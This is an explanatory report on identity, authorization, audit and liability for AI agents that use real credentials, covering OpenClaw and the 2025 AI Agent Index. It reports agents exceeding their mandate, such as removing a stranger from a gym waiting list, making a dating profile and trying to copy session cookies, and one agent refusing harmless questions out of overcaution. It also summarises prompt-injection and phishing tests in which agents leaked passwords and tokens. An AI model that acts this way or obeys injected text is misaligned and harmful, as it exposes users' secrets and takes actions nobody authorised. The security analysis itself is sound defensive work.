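# Standards for AI Agents That Act with Real Credentials: Identity, Authorization, Audit and Liability

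## What it means for an AI agent to act with real credentials

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and using tools, with limited human supervision. Companies and private users now let agents log in to mail accounts, pay for goods, change customer records and run code on servers. The agent gains access to each system by presenting a credential, which is anything the system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The credential is real in that the system treats the agent's actions as valid, so money moves and records change. Engineers and legislators designed the rules for such actions around people and conventional programs. Rules for agents are newer, and most are drafts, voluntary guidance or laws written for other purposes.

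### Steps chosen at run time

An ordinary script carries out instructions its author wrote. A chatbot produces text, which a person reads and then uses or ignores. AWS, which sells agent services, opens its post *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* with this contrast and says agents differ from both because they plan a series of actions and then carry it out. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary, gives two office examples. An assistant that drafts an email still needs a person to press send, but an agent that manages a calendar can accept invitations and move meetings while its owner is offline.

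An AI agent works in a loop. It passes its instructions to a model, fetches the document or runs the tool that the model's output calls for, and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. Nobody writes the sequence in advance. An administrator who sets up access for a payroll script can read the code and list every database it touches. For an agent told to "sort out my travel for March", the list depends on what the agent finds along the way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks industry how to limit an agent's access when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

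The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, relayed a news report of 10 August about an AI agent in Australia that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not undo. A user who asks an agent to book classes and hands over a gym login has little reason to think of waiting lists.

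### What counts as a credential

Credentials differ in what they prove and how much access they give. A password shows only that someone knows a secret, and it gives access to everything the account can do. A session cookie is data that a browser keeps after login so that the user does not have to log in again, and anyone who copies it can often continue the session. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request to another program. An access token is used similarly, but it can be limited by an expiry time, by the service that should accept it, and by a scope, which is a label stating the kinds of action it permits. The holder of a cryptographic key can prove possession by signing a message, without sending the key itself.

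Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that neither a bearer token nor an API key proves who is calling. It adds that API keys usually give broad access with no finer limits, and that people leave both kinds of secret unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent makes this worse by carrying its secrets across many tools and networks. One partial remedy is to tie the token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

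Most organisations do not yet seem to have adopted that remedy. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, repeats another source's estimate that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. These figures give a rough indication at best.

### Identification, authentication, authorization and audit

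An access system has four separate jobs. Identification gives each party a unique name. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization decides what an authenticated party may do. Audit keeps a record that someone can later use to reconstruct what happened. A system can do one of these well and fail at another. An agent with a secure cryptographic identity may still have far too much access, and if six agents share a tightly limited API key, no one can tell from the key which of them used it.

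Agents are harder to identify than people because it is not obvious what an agent's name should refer to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions, tools and credentials) and the process running on a particular machine. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. Its instructions can also change, sometimes because an attacker alters them, while its credentials stay the same. Authenticating the process therefore confirms that a trusted program is connecting but gives no assurance about what it will do next.

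Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles. NIST's paper argues instead that existing identity standards are the foundation and need extending. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Galluzzo told an industry conference that respondents to NIST's paper split along these lines, with the larger group favouring evolution. A better reason for starting afresh than agents' unpredictable behaviour is that many copies of an agent can act at the same time under one name, which a human employee cannot do. Unpredictability is not a strong reason because identity documents such as passports do not predict their holders' conduct either.

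### One expense report, two log entries

Suppose an employee, Ruth, wants an agent to file an expense report for a work trip. Ruth is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. She could give the agent her password to the company's expense system, and the agent would log in and submit the report. Alternatively, the company could issue the agent its own credential, and Ruth could authorise it to submit reports for her.

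| | Agent uses Ruth's password | Agent uses its own credential |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ruth | Ruth |
| Acting party | no entry | expense-agent-4 |
| Action | submitted report 881, €412 | submitted report 881, €412 |

The first arrangement is impersonation, in which the agent uses the principal's own credentials and the system records only the principal. If Ruth later says she never filed report 881, no one can tell from the log whether Ruth, her agent, or a thief who found the password in the agent's settings filed it. The second arrangement is delegation, in which the agent acts under its own identity with authority Ruth has delegated to it, and the system records both of them. The company can also cancel the agent's credential without locking Ruth out.

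*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the technical meanings of impersonation and delegation. It specifies how to swap one security token for another in OAuth, the widely used protocol for giving a program part of a user's access. Under impersonation, party A is "indistinguishable from B" to whoever receives the token. Under delegation, the token has one field for Ruth and another, labelled "act" for actor, for the agent. To get a delegation token, the agent's software must send the issuing server two proofs, one representing Ruth and one representing the agent.

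If the expense agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the issuing server can place the first agent's name inside the entry for the second, so the token records who acted earlier. The receiving system must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, and the earlier names are just for information.

An agent that impersonates a user can still have limited access. A token that names only Ruth can expire within the hour and cover only expense reports, though the record will not name the agent. If Ruth shares her password instead, the record still omits the agent and those limits are lost too. With delegation, the agent's name reaches the log only if the issuing server includes it in the token, which Jones and colleagues leave optional, and the expense system then records it. These problems are harder to solve outside the workplace, because a shop or a bank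 does not control its customers' agents and, as NIST notes, may struggle to tell an agent from a person when the customer has shared a password.

### How valid credentials go wrong

Least privilege is the rule that a party gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Ruth's agent should be able to submit a report this week but not approve one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives examples of how organisations break this rule. One is a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Another is a system that checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can keep exploiting an outdated approval.

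Tight limits matter more for agents because of prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. A hotel invoice could contain a request, in white letters on a white page, to add €2,000 payable to another account. The model receives both its user's instructions and the invoice as text, and it may fail to distinguish them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-reading agent to download malware.

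An agent that obeys the invoice is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. An ordinary request can also do this, without any injected text. In a hypothetical case from the same guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to install software patches. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because nothing checks the request against the employee's own permissions.

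Delegation alone does not prevent this. The log would correctly record that the agent acted. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker who takes over a minor tool approves payments through a procurement agent, and the audit logs look legitimate because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, a summary of NIST guidance from October 2026, stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, and access decisions that follow fixed rules and are separate from the agent's own choices.

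Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having taken or approved an action. Finance and health care depend on it, and shared passwords destroy it. Having a person approve each step could restore it, but NIST expects people to tire of the prompts, and a reflexive click is weak evidence of what the person agreed to. NIST compares this fatigue to the effect of an attack in which criminals flood a user with login requests until the user taps "approve".

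### How binding a norm can be

Documents about agents can look alike, even using the same capitalized MUST, but differ greatly in who has to follow them. An individual's draft has the least authority. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. For example, McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to record agents as actors in tokens. The draft lists its intended status as "Standards Track", but it is one independent author's proposal that nobody is required to follow, and it expires on 1 November 2026.

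An adopted specification ranks one step higher. The token-exchange document by Jones and colleagues went through public review, represents IETF consensus and has the steering group's approval. Its requirements still apply only to those who choose to implement it. In practice, that choice can narrow once large suppliers adopt a specification, because everyone who wants to connect to them has to implement it too.

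Government guidance comes from public bodies but is not binding in itself. Examples include the Australian-led document and ten practices that NIST and two US security agencies issued on 16 October 2026 for handling incidents when agents are in training or under evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, which describes those practices, uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier American documents have "AI", because a presidential order of September 2026 changed the official vocabulary. According to Mondaq's commentary, NIST's work on agents is expected to produce de facto standards, and a contract or a statute can make any guidance compulsory for those it covers. There is little material so far. Galluzzo said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his centre begins such a project, according to Biometric Update.

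A certifiable standard is one that an outside auditor can check an organisation against and issue a certificate for. The main example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. Certification is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it, but an organisation can lose its certificate.

Law is at the top because it binds people who never agreed to it. However, Otsuka and colleagues note that Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, which they list among the relevant laws, contains no binding obligations. In April 2026, they found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Older laws still apply to these agents. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, pointed out at the conference where Galluzzo spoke that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules.

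Each of the nine cases below falls on this scale, some at several points. The scale measures only legal force, and a specification that every supplier has implemented may change behaviour more than an unenforced statute does.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each case: which agent acted, for whom, within what limits, and who is accountable for the result? When NIST asked for advice on securing agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, similarly argued that no one can address agent security adequately without settling how agents authenticate and obtain credentials, and how their actions are traced to responsible parties.

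Good records can largely answer the first three questions. For the €2,000 on the doctored invoice, they would show that expense-agent-4 acted for Ruth with permission to submit reports, but not who bears the loss. An agent has no legal personality and cannot pay, so the loss falls on Ruth, her employer, the agent's developer or the operator of the expense system, depending on contracts and on law that mostly predates agents.

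## OpenClaw: agents that run on their users' own logins

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It commonly works through its owner's existing accounts, so its actions look like the owner's to a mail provider or a shop.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025 and renamed it several times (earlier names included Clawdbot and Moltbot) before settling on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. Around that time, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* reported that the project had more than 85,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub after about a week. By 26 August it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and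 securing it*, which calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars are a poor count of users, since people can bookmark a project without running it or run it without bookmarking it.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation now looks after OpenClaw. In March the Chinese government moved to restrict its use in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks.

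### What the agent can reach

Depending on what its owner connects, OpenClaw can read and write files, run commands, browse the web, shop, and send emails and messages. Krebs on Security (2026) adds that OpenClaw's design lets it act without waiting for a request.

Two examples from the announcement of OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, show how an agent's access grows. In the first, an agent watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends the parent a Telegram message about homework. This agent needs read access to one inbox and a way to message one person. In the second, a user's brother asks which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt and answers him. This agent has to search all the user's mail and write to other people in the user's name.

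TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, an opinion article by an employee of a security firm, argues that the main danger is that one assistant now has access to mail, calendars and finance tools, which organisations used to secure separately. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that a wrong permission setting can give OpenClaw more authority than its user realises.

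Some owners also sent their agents to other sites. Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026, is a forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. Owners vouched for their agents with a message on X, but the site at first could not check whether an agent or a person was writing. The security company Wiz then found that a misconfigured Moltbook database exposed 1.5 million API tokens and 35,000 email addresses, according to Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security*. Anyone who copied a token could post as the agent it belonged to. In February a computer science student said his agent, which he had told to explore such sites, had made a dating profile for him without his explicit direction.

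### What the maintainers have changed

Each OpenClaw installation is meant for one trusted person or one team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner gave it. The default settings therefore focus on limiting who can reach the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a normal installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the model.

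The defaults are much looser about what the agent may do once it has an instruction. It runs commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval, which the maintainers describe as intentional. Sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, is also off by default in version 2.0, TechSpot reports.

These defaults matter to a dispute over *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, allowed broad command-line access and used no sandbox, then wrote as if every user had that setup. He is right that the guardrails matter, and the paper now acknowledges that they were off. But by September, OpenClaw's default settings had no sandbox or approval prompts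 either.

The maintainers have changed more in how OpenClaw handles secrets. At the start of 2026, it kept every API key in one unencrypted file that every skill (an add-on for the agent) could read, according to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*. Auth0 belongs to Okta, which sells identity software. Security researchers found 341 malicious skills in the project's public registry and, by February, more than 800, about a fifth of the total. The attackers mainly wanted the file of API keys.

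Owners can now replace a key in the settings with a reference to a password manager or similar store, from which OpenClaw fetches the key when it starts. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* describes these references as optional and cautions that the agent can still read any key left in an ordinary file. Version 2.0 also masks requests for credentials, so that secrets stay out of the chat history and the model's input. These measures hide keys but do not limit what the accounts behind them can do, so an agent that has never seen the mail password can still delete mail if its mail tool allows it.

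Outsiders have examined OpenClaw's code extensively. By Steinberger's count, the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which the maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarizes the project's own account, reports that the security company Trail of Bits later confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical, and that the maintainers have fixed those that needed action. One lesson from the audit was that revoking an agent's access should also stop any task already under way. The Australian Signals Directorate's example of a system that checks permissions only at start-up has the same weakness.

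### Okta's tests

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports tests that Okta's threat researchers ran on OpenClaw agents. The researchers tried to deceive the agents in conversation and to inject instructions, both directly through the chat and indirectly through other material. Kirk and Daly name three underlying models.

The worst disclosure involved dolphin-mistral:7b, a model built without the usual safeguards. The testers asked it to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The agent put its entire credential store, including passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens, into the email field, though nobody had asked for any credentials. Its instructions had mentioned only that it had access to a tool for managing credentials.

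The testers told the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to act as an IT helpdesk administrator. It fetched a Wi-Fi password from Keychain, Apple's password store, and sent it to the attacker through Telegram. It could do so because the user had earlier clicked "always allow" for some Keychain items.

The test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumed that an attacker had already taken over the owner's Telegram account. The testers asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but not to show it in the chat, since that would be unsafe. The agent displayed the refresh token, a long-lasting secret used to obtain new access tokens, in a command-line window. The testers then reset the agent, which erased its record of the conversation, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. Neither request on its own looks like a request to give a secret to a stranger, but the agent posted the screenshot, with the token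 in it, to the chat.

In another test, an agent handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account, then advised its user to revoke the token. Kirk and Daly do not name the model.

Kirk and Daly do not report how many times they ran each test or how often the agents disclosed secrets, so their results show that such disclosures can happen but not how likely they are. Claude models often refused suspicious requests, and one agent became so cautious that it would not answer harmless questions. Kirk and Daly conclude that identity providers are well placed to solve the problem. Their post also advertises Okta's product for AI agents, so Okta stands to gain from this conclusion. Their simpler point, that an agent cannot disclose a secret it never received, holds regardless of Okta's interest.

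Varonis, another security vendor, ran phishing tests on OpenClaw agents that used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and had access to invented company data. In two scenarios the agents disclosed sensitive data such as AWS credentials and customer records, according to OffSeq's *OpenClaw AI agent found falling for phishing attacks, spills user data*. A stricter configuration blocked some of the attacks. These tests are also only examples, but they make it unlikely that the problem is confined to one family of models.

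### Four shortcuts and what NIST would put in their place

In their blog post of 27 August 2026, NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo criticise five practices, and an OpenClaw owner can easily follow all five at once. The post draws on public comments and conversations with industry but contains no measurements of how well the alternatives work.

Giving an agent a user's password is quick and needs no cooperation from the service. But the agent then impersonates the user, so the record doesn't show that an agent acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. Companies can already buy products that do this. For consumers, the FIDO industry group is in the early stages of developing agent login credentials linked to a user's identity.

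An API key that never expires is often the fastest way to get a prototype running, but an agent that exists for ten minutes may leave behind a key that works for years. NIST's alternative is a short-lived, tightly limited access token, which existing standards such as OAuth can already provide.

Companies tend to grant permissions by job role, and employees collect more over time. A person may never use the extra permissions, but an agent may find them while trying several routes to its goal. In one of Okta's tests, an agent searching X opened a browser without the user's login. It accepted a suggestion to copy the session cookies from the user's own browser, and only technical trouble stopped it. NIST proposes narrower permissions for each task and better management of credentials across the organisation, since agents may find forgotten credentials.

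Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also recommend that software outside the model block every tool call that no rule permits. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* points out that this check still works after an attacker has manipulated the model.

Many developers prefer to work on their own machines, where an agent running under the developer's account can use everything already there. The agent then acts under the developer's name and with all of the developer's access, and the employer cannot easily keep a central list of such agents. NIST expects developers to keep running agents locally and recommends confining them, for instance in a sandbox. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend a separate operating-system user or machine for each group of people who trust one another. An owner who does this, and copies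 across only the files the agent needs, removes much of the danger without waiting for a new standard.

### Why approval prompts wear out

The fifth practice is relying on a person to approve the agent's actions. This is appealing because the agent proposes, the person decides and the log records the consent, which seems to provide both control and accountability.

Suppose Ruth's agent asks for permission before it opens each file and loads each page. Nearly every request is harmless, so reading carefully almost never changes her answer, and refusing halts the work. After forty harmless requests, she has good reason to expect that the next one is harmless too. She may well click "allow" on the forty-first, a request to forward her invoices to a stranger, and the log will then record that she consented.

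*Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, a post on OpenClaw's blog, describes approval prompts arriving faster than anyone can read them, until some users switch them off by turning on "YOLO mode" so that work can continue. The maintainers draw on experience with their own users, while NIST argues by analogy with floods of login requests. The two accounts agree and the mechanism is plausible, but neither source gives figures for how often people approve prompts without reading them.

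Even a careful reader can also miss what a prompt would allow. A command that deletes files can be nested inside one that starts a new command line, and a filter that checks only the outer command will let it through. OpenClaw now inspects many of these nested commands and highlights the programs inside them. This makes each prompt easier to judge but doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

Sorting actions by their stakes can reduce the number a person must review. Under the AWS and SANS guidance, high-impact actions go to a person, and low-impact ones run unattended when confidence is high. But somebody has to sort the actions beforehand, and that person would probably have rated a gym booking as low-impact, even though the Australian agent removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes.

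OpenClaw also offers users of OpenAI models a feature called Auto Review, in which a second AI agent replaces the person at some approval points. This agent can check every request, however many there are. But an attacker might manipulate it, and its approval is not evidence that the user agreed.

NIST's post mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person approves a course of action in advance. The post says only that these can keep sensitive information out of prompts and reduce fatigue, but they could have other benefits. For example, before booking Ruth's travel for March, the agent could list its steps: read her March calendar, search for trains, buy one return ticket for at most €150, and add the journey to her calendar. Ruth reads and approves the list once, before the agent starts. Software outside the model then allows those steps and blocks everything else. If hidden text on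 a web page tells the agent to email her contacts, that step fails or triggers a prompt because it isn't in the plan. Prompts are now rare enough that Ruth notices them. Her approval is also better evidence, because it covers a specific purchase with a price limit.

But an agent chooses its steps as it goes. If the trains are full, it needs a new plan, and approving frequent revisions brings the fatigue back. Ruth could approve something vaguer, such as "arrange my travel", but that limits the agent little more than giving it her password did. A reader commenting under NIST's post notes that after people grant authority, an agent may switch tools, pass work to another agent or reach different data. An approval can also outlast the reason for it, as the "always allow" setting did in Okta's Wi-Fi test. OpenClaw 2.0 partly addresses this by cancelling a one-time approval when the automation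 it covers changes its behaviour.

Agents can ask users for information as well as permission. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open protocol that connects agents to external tools and data, lets them request more input from the user partway through a task. NIST warns that an agent could use this feature to ask for a password, which would bring back credential sharing, and notes that the protocol discourages this use. In one of Okta's tests, OpenClaw asked for the user's X login in a Telegram chat that was not end-to-end encrypted.

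### The case for the shared login

Sharing a login with an agent works today, whereas a service may not offer agents their own way to sign in. For example, a parent who wants an agent to check a school website may find only a login page for people. Kirk and Daly note that OpenClaw can store secrets in its own settings when a service does not support OAuth.

Where a safer route exists, it can take much more effort. The owner can connect OpenClaw to a Google account without sharing a password by using a tool that Steinberger wrote, but must first create a private application in Google's developer console, authorise it with selected permissions and store the resulting token in Keychain. Pasting a password into a chat takes seconds. NIST accepts that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure way is also the easy way. OpenClaw 2.0 has made sharing existing credentials easier, because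 its setup begins with the API keys and subscriptions already on the user's computer.

SC Media describes a catch-22 in which an agent with very little access is safe but cannot do its job. Sharing a login may be reasonable for someone who stores only their own data, keeps backups and gives the agent no access to anything that can move money. The case for sharing is weaker when other people could be harmed. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had not agreed to that risk, and an inbox contains other people's messages as well as its owner's.

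For some tasks, users can limit an agent's access without any change to the services. The parent in OpenClaw's first example could open a separate mail account for the agent and forward only the school's emails to it. The parent could cancel that login at any time, and the agent could not read the rest of the mail. The brother's question about the iPad is harder to handle this way, because the receipt could be anywhere in the inbox.

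## The 2025 AI Agent Index: what thirty deployed agents disclose

OpenClaw's maintainers publish its default settings, but most widely used agents are closed commercial products, so outsiders depend on what their developers choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what was public about 30 leading products on 31 December 2025. The study came out in February 2026, and a peer-reviewed conference published it in June.

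### Choosing the thirty

The 2025 AI Agent Index started with 95 candidates found using AI search tools. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the chat window and handle loosely worded instructions. In practice, this meant it needed write access to a computer and had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own. It also had to be publicly available, general in purpose and usable without engineering skills. The product also had to meet at least one test of importance: 10,000 searches, 20,000 GitHub stars, or a developer that was either worth at least $1 billion or part of one of several AI safety or transparency schemes.

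The project's website, AI Agent Index, sorts the products by how people mainly use them.

| Category | Products |
|---|---|
| Chat (12) | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Agent and Codex (OpenAI); Claude and Claude Code (Anthropic); Gemini and Gemini CLI (Google); Perplexity; Manus; Kimi OK Computer; MiniMax Agent; AutoGLM |
| Browser (5) | ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI); Comet (Perplexity); Opera Neon; Mobile-Agent (Alibaba); UI-TARS-desktop (ByteDance) |
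| Enterprise (13) | Agent Builder (OpenAI); Gemini Enterprise (Google); Copilot Agents (Microsoft); Breeze Agents (HubSpot); Agentforce (Salesforce); Joule Agents (SAP); watsonx Orchestrate (IBM); AI Agents (ServiceNow); Action Agent (Writer); Glean Agents; n8n; Zapier Agents; Browser Use |

Most of the enterprise products are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For each platform, the researchers described the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. OpenClaw, a few weeks old at the cutoff, was not among the candidates.

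The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 45 fields for each of thirty agents, from price and legal name to sandboxing and outside tests, for a total of 1,350 entries. Seven of the researchers filled these in from public documents and demos, opening accounts where they could, and a second person reviewed each entry. They ran no experiments, so they did not check, for instance, how an agent identifies itself to a website.

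The 2025 AI Agent Index sent developers draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. By publication, 23% of the developers had replied in some form, but they had commented substantively on only 4 of the 30 products. The request ran across the year-end holidays, so the low response rate is weak evidence either that developers accepted the entries or that they had something to hide.

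### What a website or a bystander can tell

For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI. Someone who receives an email from such an agent may reasonably assume a person wrote it. Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent, which may not know this is its job or may prefer not to mention the AI.

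A website can try to identify an agent by its user-agent string. This is a line of text, normally sent with each web request, that names the software making the request. Any program can send any text, so a careful website also checks the sender's network address against the developer's published list. Seven products have both a stable string and published address ranges. Anthropic publishes three names for Claude's web traffic but no fixed addresses, so a website can't use this check to catch an impostor using one of those names.

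Six products send user-agent strings like Chrome's from home or local IP addresses. This may simply follow from the design when an agent works inside its user's own browser. But Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, which lets a website check them against a key that OpenAI publishes. The signature confirms which product sent the request but does not, by itself, identify the user the agent is acting for.

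The Model Context Protocol is much more common, with support in 20 of the 30 products and 12 of the 13 enterprise ones. This support shows only that the agents can connect to tools in a standard way. None of the 45 fields specifically covers whether an agent logs in with its user's credentials or its own, or how narrow its access tokens are. Readers therefore can't tell from the Index how many of the 30 agents impersonate their users and how many act by delegation. That difference determines whether Ruth's expense system records her agent at all.

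### Stops, records and tests

Twenty products document a way to pause or stop the agent. Mobile-Agent, Breeze, watsonx and n8n have no documented way to stop their agents, even though the agents run autonomously. Some enterprise platforms only let a company stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so it can't stop one agent without interrupting the others.

Ten products show users a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six show a summary of the reasoning without details of the tools. Twelve offer no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many enterprise products, the public documents don't make clear whether a customer can follow a single run, so a buyer may not know whether it could reconstruct an unwanted change.

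Developers disclose the least about testing. Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 products and no internal safety results for 25. Security and management certificates were more common, and only five products had no documented compliance standard.

The 2025 AI Agent Index lists four systems with a system card for the agent itself, a document in which the developer reports risks and tests: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But the distinction between agent cards and model cards is not always clear. One of the paper's case studies counts only two such systems, and the entry for Claude Code cites a section of the card for its underlying model, Opus 4.5. The distinction matters because testing the model alone cannot show how the agent behaves once a developer adds tools, memory and permissions.

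### HubSpot's Breeze and the split of control

HubSpot sells software that businesses use to keep customer records and run marketing and sales. Its Breeze agents work inside that software, and Staufer and colleagues use them to show how several companies can shape one agent. According to the study, OpenAI supplies the models. HubSpot picks the model automatically, writes the basic prompt templates and provides the tools. The customer fills in the templates, sets permissions and chooses the event that starts the agent.

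By default, an agent created by a customer needs approval for its actions. But an agent that starts automatically, say when a customer record changes, can run in the background without approval. HubSpot also markets Breeze on its independence, and its *Spotlight product deep dive* contrasts Breeze with AI tools that "need constant supervision".

Suppose a furniture shop has Breeze email a discount to any customer whose record changes to "lapsed". An employee imports a file that wrongly marks 3,000 active customers as lapsed, and Breeze emails them all overnight. The shop supplied the bad data and let the agent send the emails without approval. HubSpot might have held back such an unusual batch, but it could not know that the records were wrong.

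Suppose one of the emails also promises a refund that the shop never offered. The error may come from the model, HubSpot's template or what the shop typed into the template. The shop cannot inspect the model, and OpenAI has no reason to know the shop's refund policy. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single entity bears clear responsibility in chains like this. Their conclusion fits the refund better than the mass mailing, where the shop made the decisive choices and a decent log would show that it did.

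OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Agent's model and the software around it, and can see the setting in which the agent works, so it can coordinate safeguards across all three. Most other developers of chat agents cannot, because they build on someone else's model. No developer in the study has much control over the external tools its agent calls.

Staufer and colleagues also suggest that Breeze has a natural sandbox because it works mainly on a company's internal data. That seems optimistic. According to *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a later profile by the security vendor Adversa AI, Breeze agents can browse the web and connect through MCP to outside services such as Notion and Zapier, and one of them sends sales emails without approval for each message. An instruction injected through a web page or an uploaded document could therefore cause an agent to send data outside the company.

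### What a blank entry proves

The Index marks an entry "None found" when the researchers found nothing public, and "None" when they confirmed that a feature was absent. A company whose entry is "None found" may still isolate its agent thoroughly without writing about it. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the University of Cambridge's press release about it, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices.

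The same caution applies to the eight safety fields, where 135 of 240 entries have no public information. One of these fields is for known incidents, and it could be blank for a product that has never had one. The study lists incidents or reported security concerns for eight products, so this could explain at most 22 of the blanks. Without that field, more than half of the remaining safety entries would still be blank. Across all 45 fields, 227 of 1,350 entries are blank, a much smaller share, partly because the fields include basic facts such as a product's name, price and website.

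Missing information about identification is firmer evidence of a real gap than missing information about sandboxing or internal tests. A sandbox can work without being described publicly, but a relying party (the website or service that must decide whether to accept an agent's request) cannot use an identifier, such as an address range, that has not been published.

Full documentation doesn't prove that an agent is safe either, as OpenClaw's published defaults show. Claude Code is the only product in the Index with information in all eight safety fields, and one of those fields records an espionage campaign that used AI.

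The index's selection criteria favour large developers and popular products. The 30 products come from 22 companies, and five are OpenAI's, so one company's policy can shift several entries at once. Large AI companies also published the most about safety, so smaller commercial developers may well disclose less than these figures suggest. Judging by OpenClaw, open-source projects could disclose more.

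### After the cutoff

The project's website still carried the 2025 edition in June 2026. The later material on Breeze shows that an entry can quickly go out of date and that a fuller page may add little. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents*, an undated page in the company's trust centre, lists 14 agents and names the same three security frameworks for each, including NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The page gives no test results, so customers can't learn from it how any agent performed against those frameworks.

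Adversa AI's profile of HubSpot's Breeze lists a Claude model as well as OpenAI models, while Staufer and colleagues found only OpenAI models. Adversa AI confirms that approval for tools that change data is on by default, reports that HubSpot has a central audit log, and repeats from the Index that a customer cannot stop a single running agent. It also reports that an outside security firm found Breeze's defences against prompt injection incomplete, but it cites no test report. The profile gives Breeze two overall risk scores, 4.01 and 2.93, so the product details deserve more weight than the ratings.

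Other researchers have begun to measure what the Index took from documents. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) compares the user-agent strings that AI scrapers sent to 20 test websites with the ones their operators declared. Some strings identified the scraper, but another looked like Microsoft's Edge browser on a Mac. Scrapers collect pages and do not act for a user, so the results don't carry over directly to agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) and *FP-Agent* (2026) study how to recognise agents by their technical traces. The first includes a test site and a logging system that others can reuse.

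Several proposals would give developers and deployers a standard form to fill in. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a July 2026 NIST draft with voluntary templates for publicly documenting AI. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners ask for an "agent card" that lists the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it connects to and evidence of least privilege. The card would cover some of the information about access that the Index leaves out.

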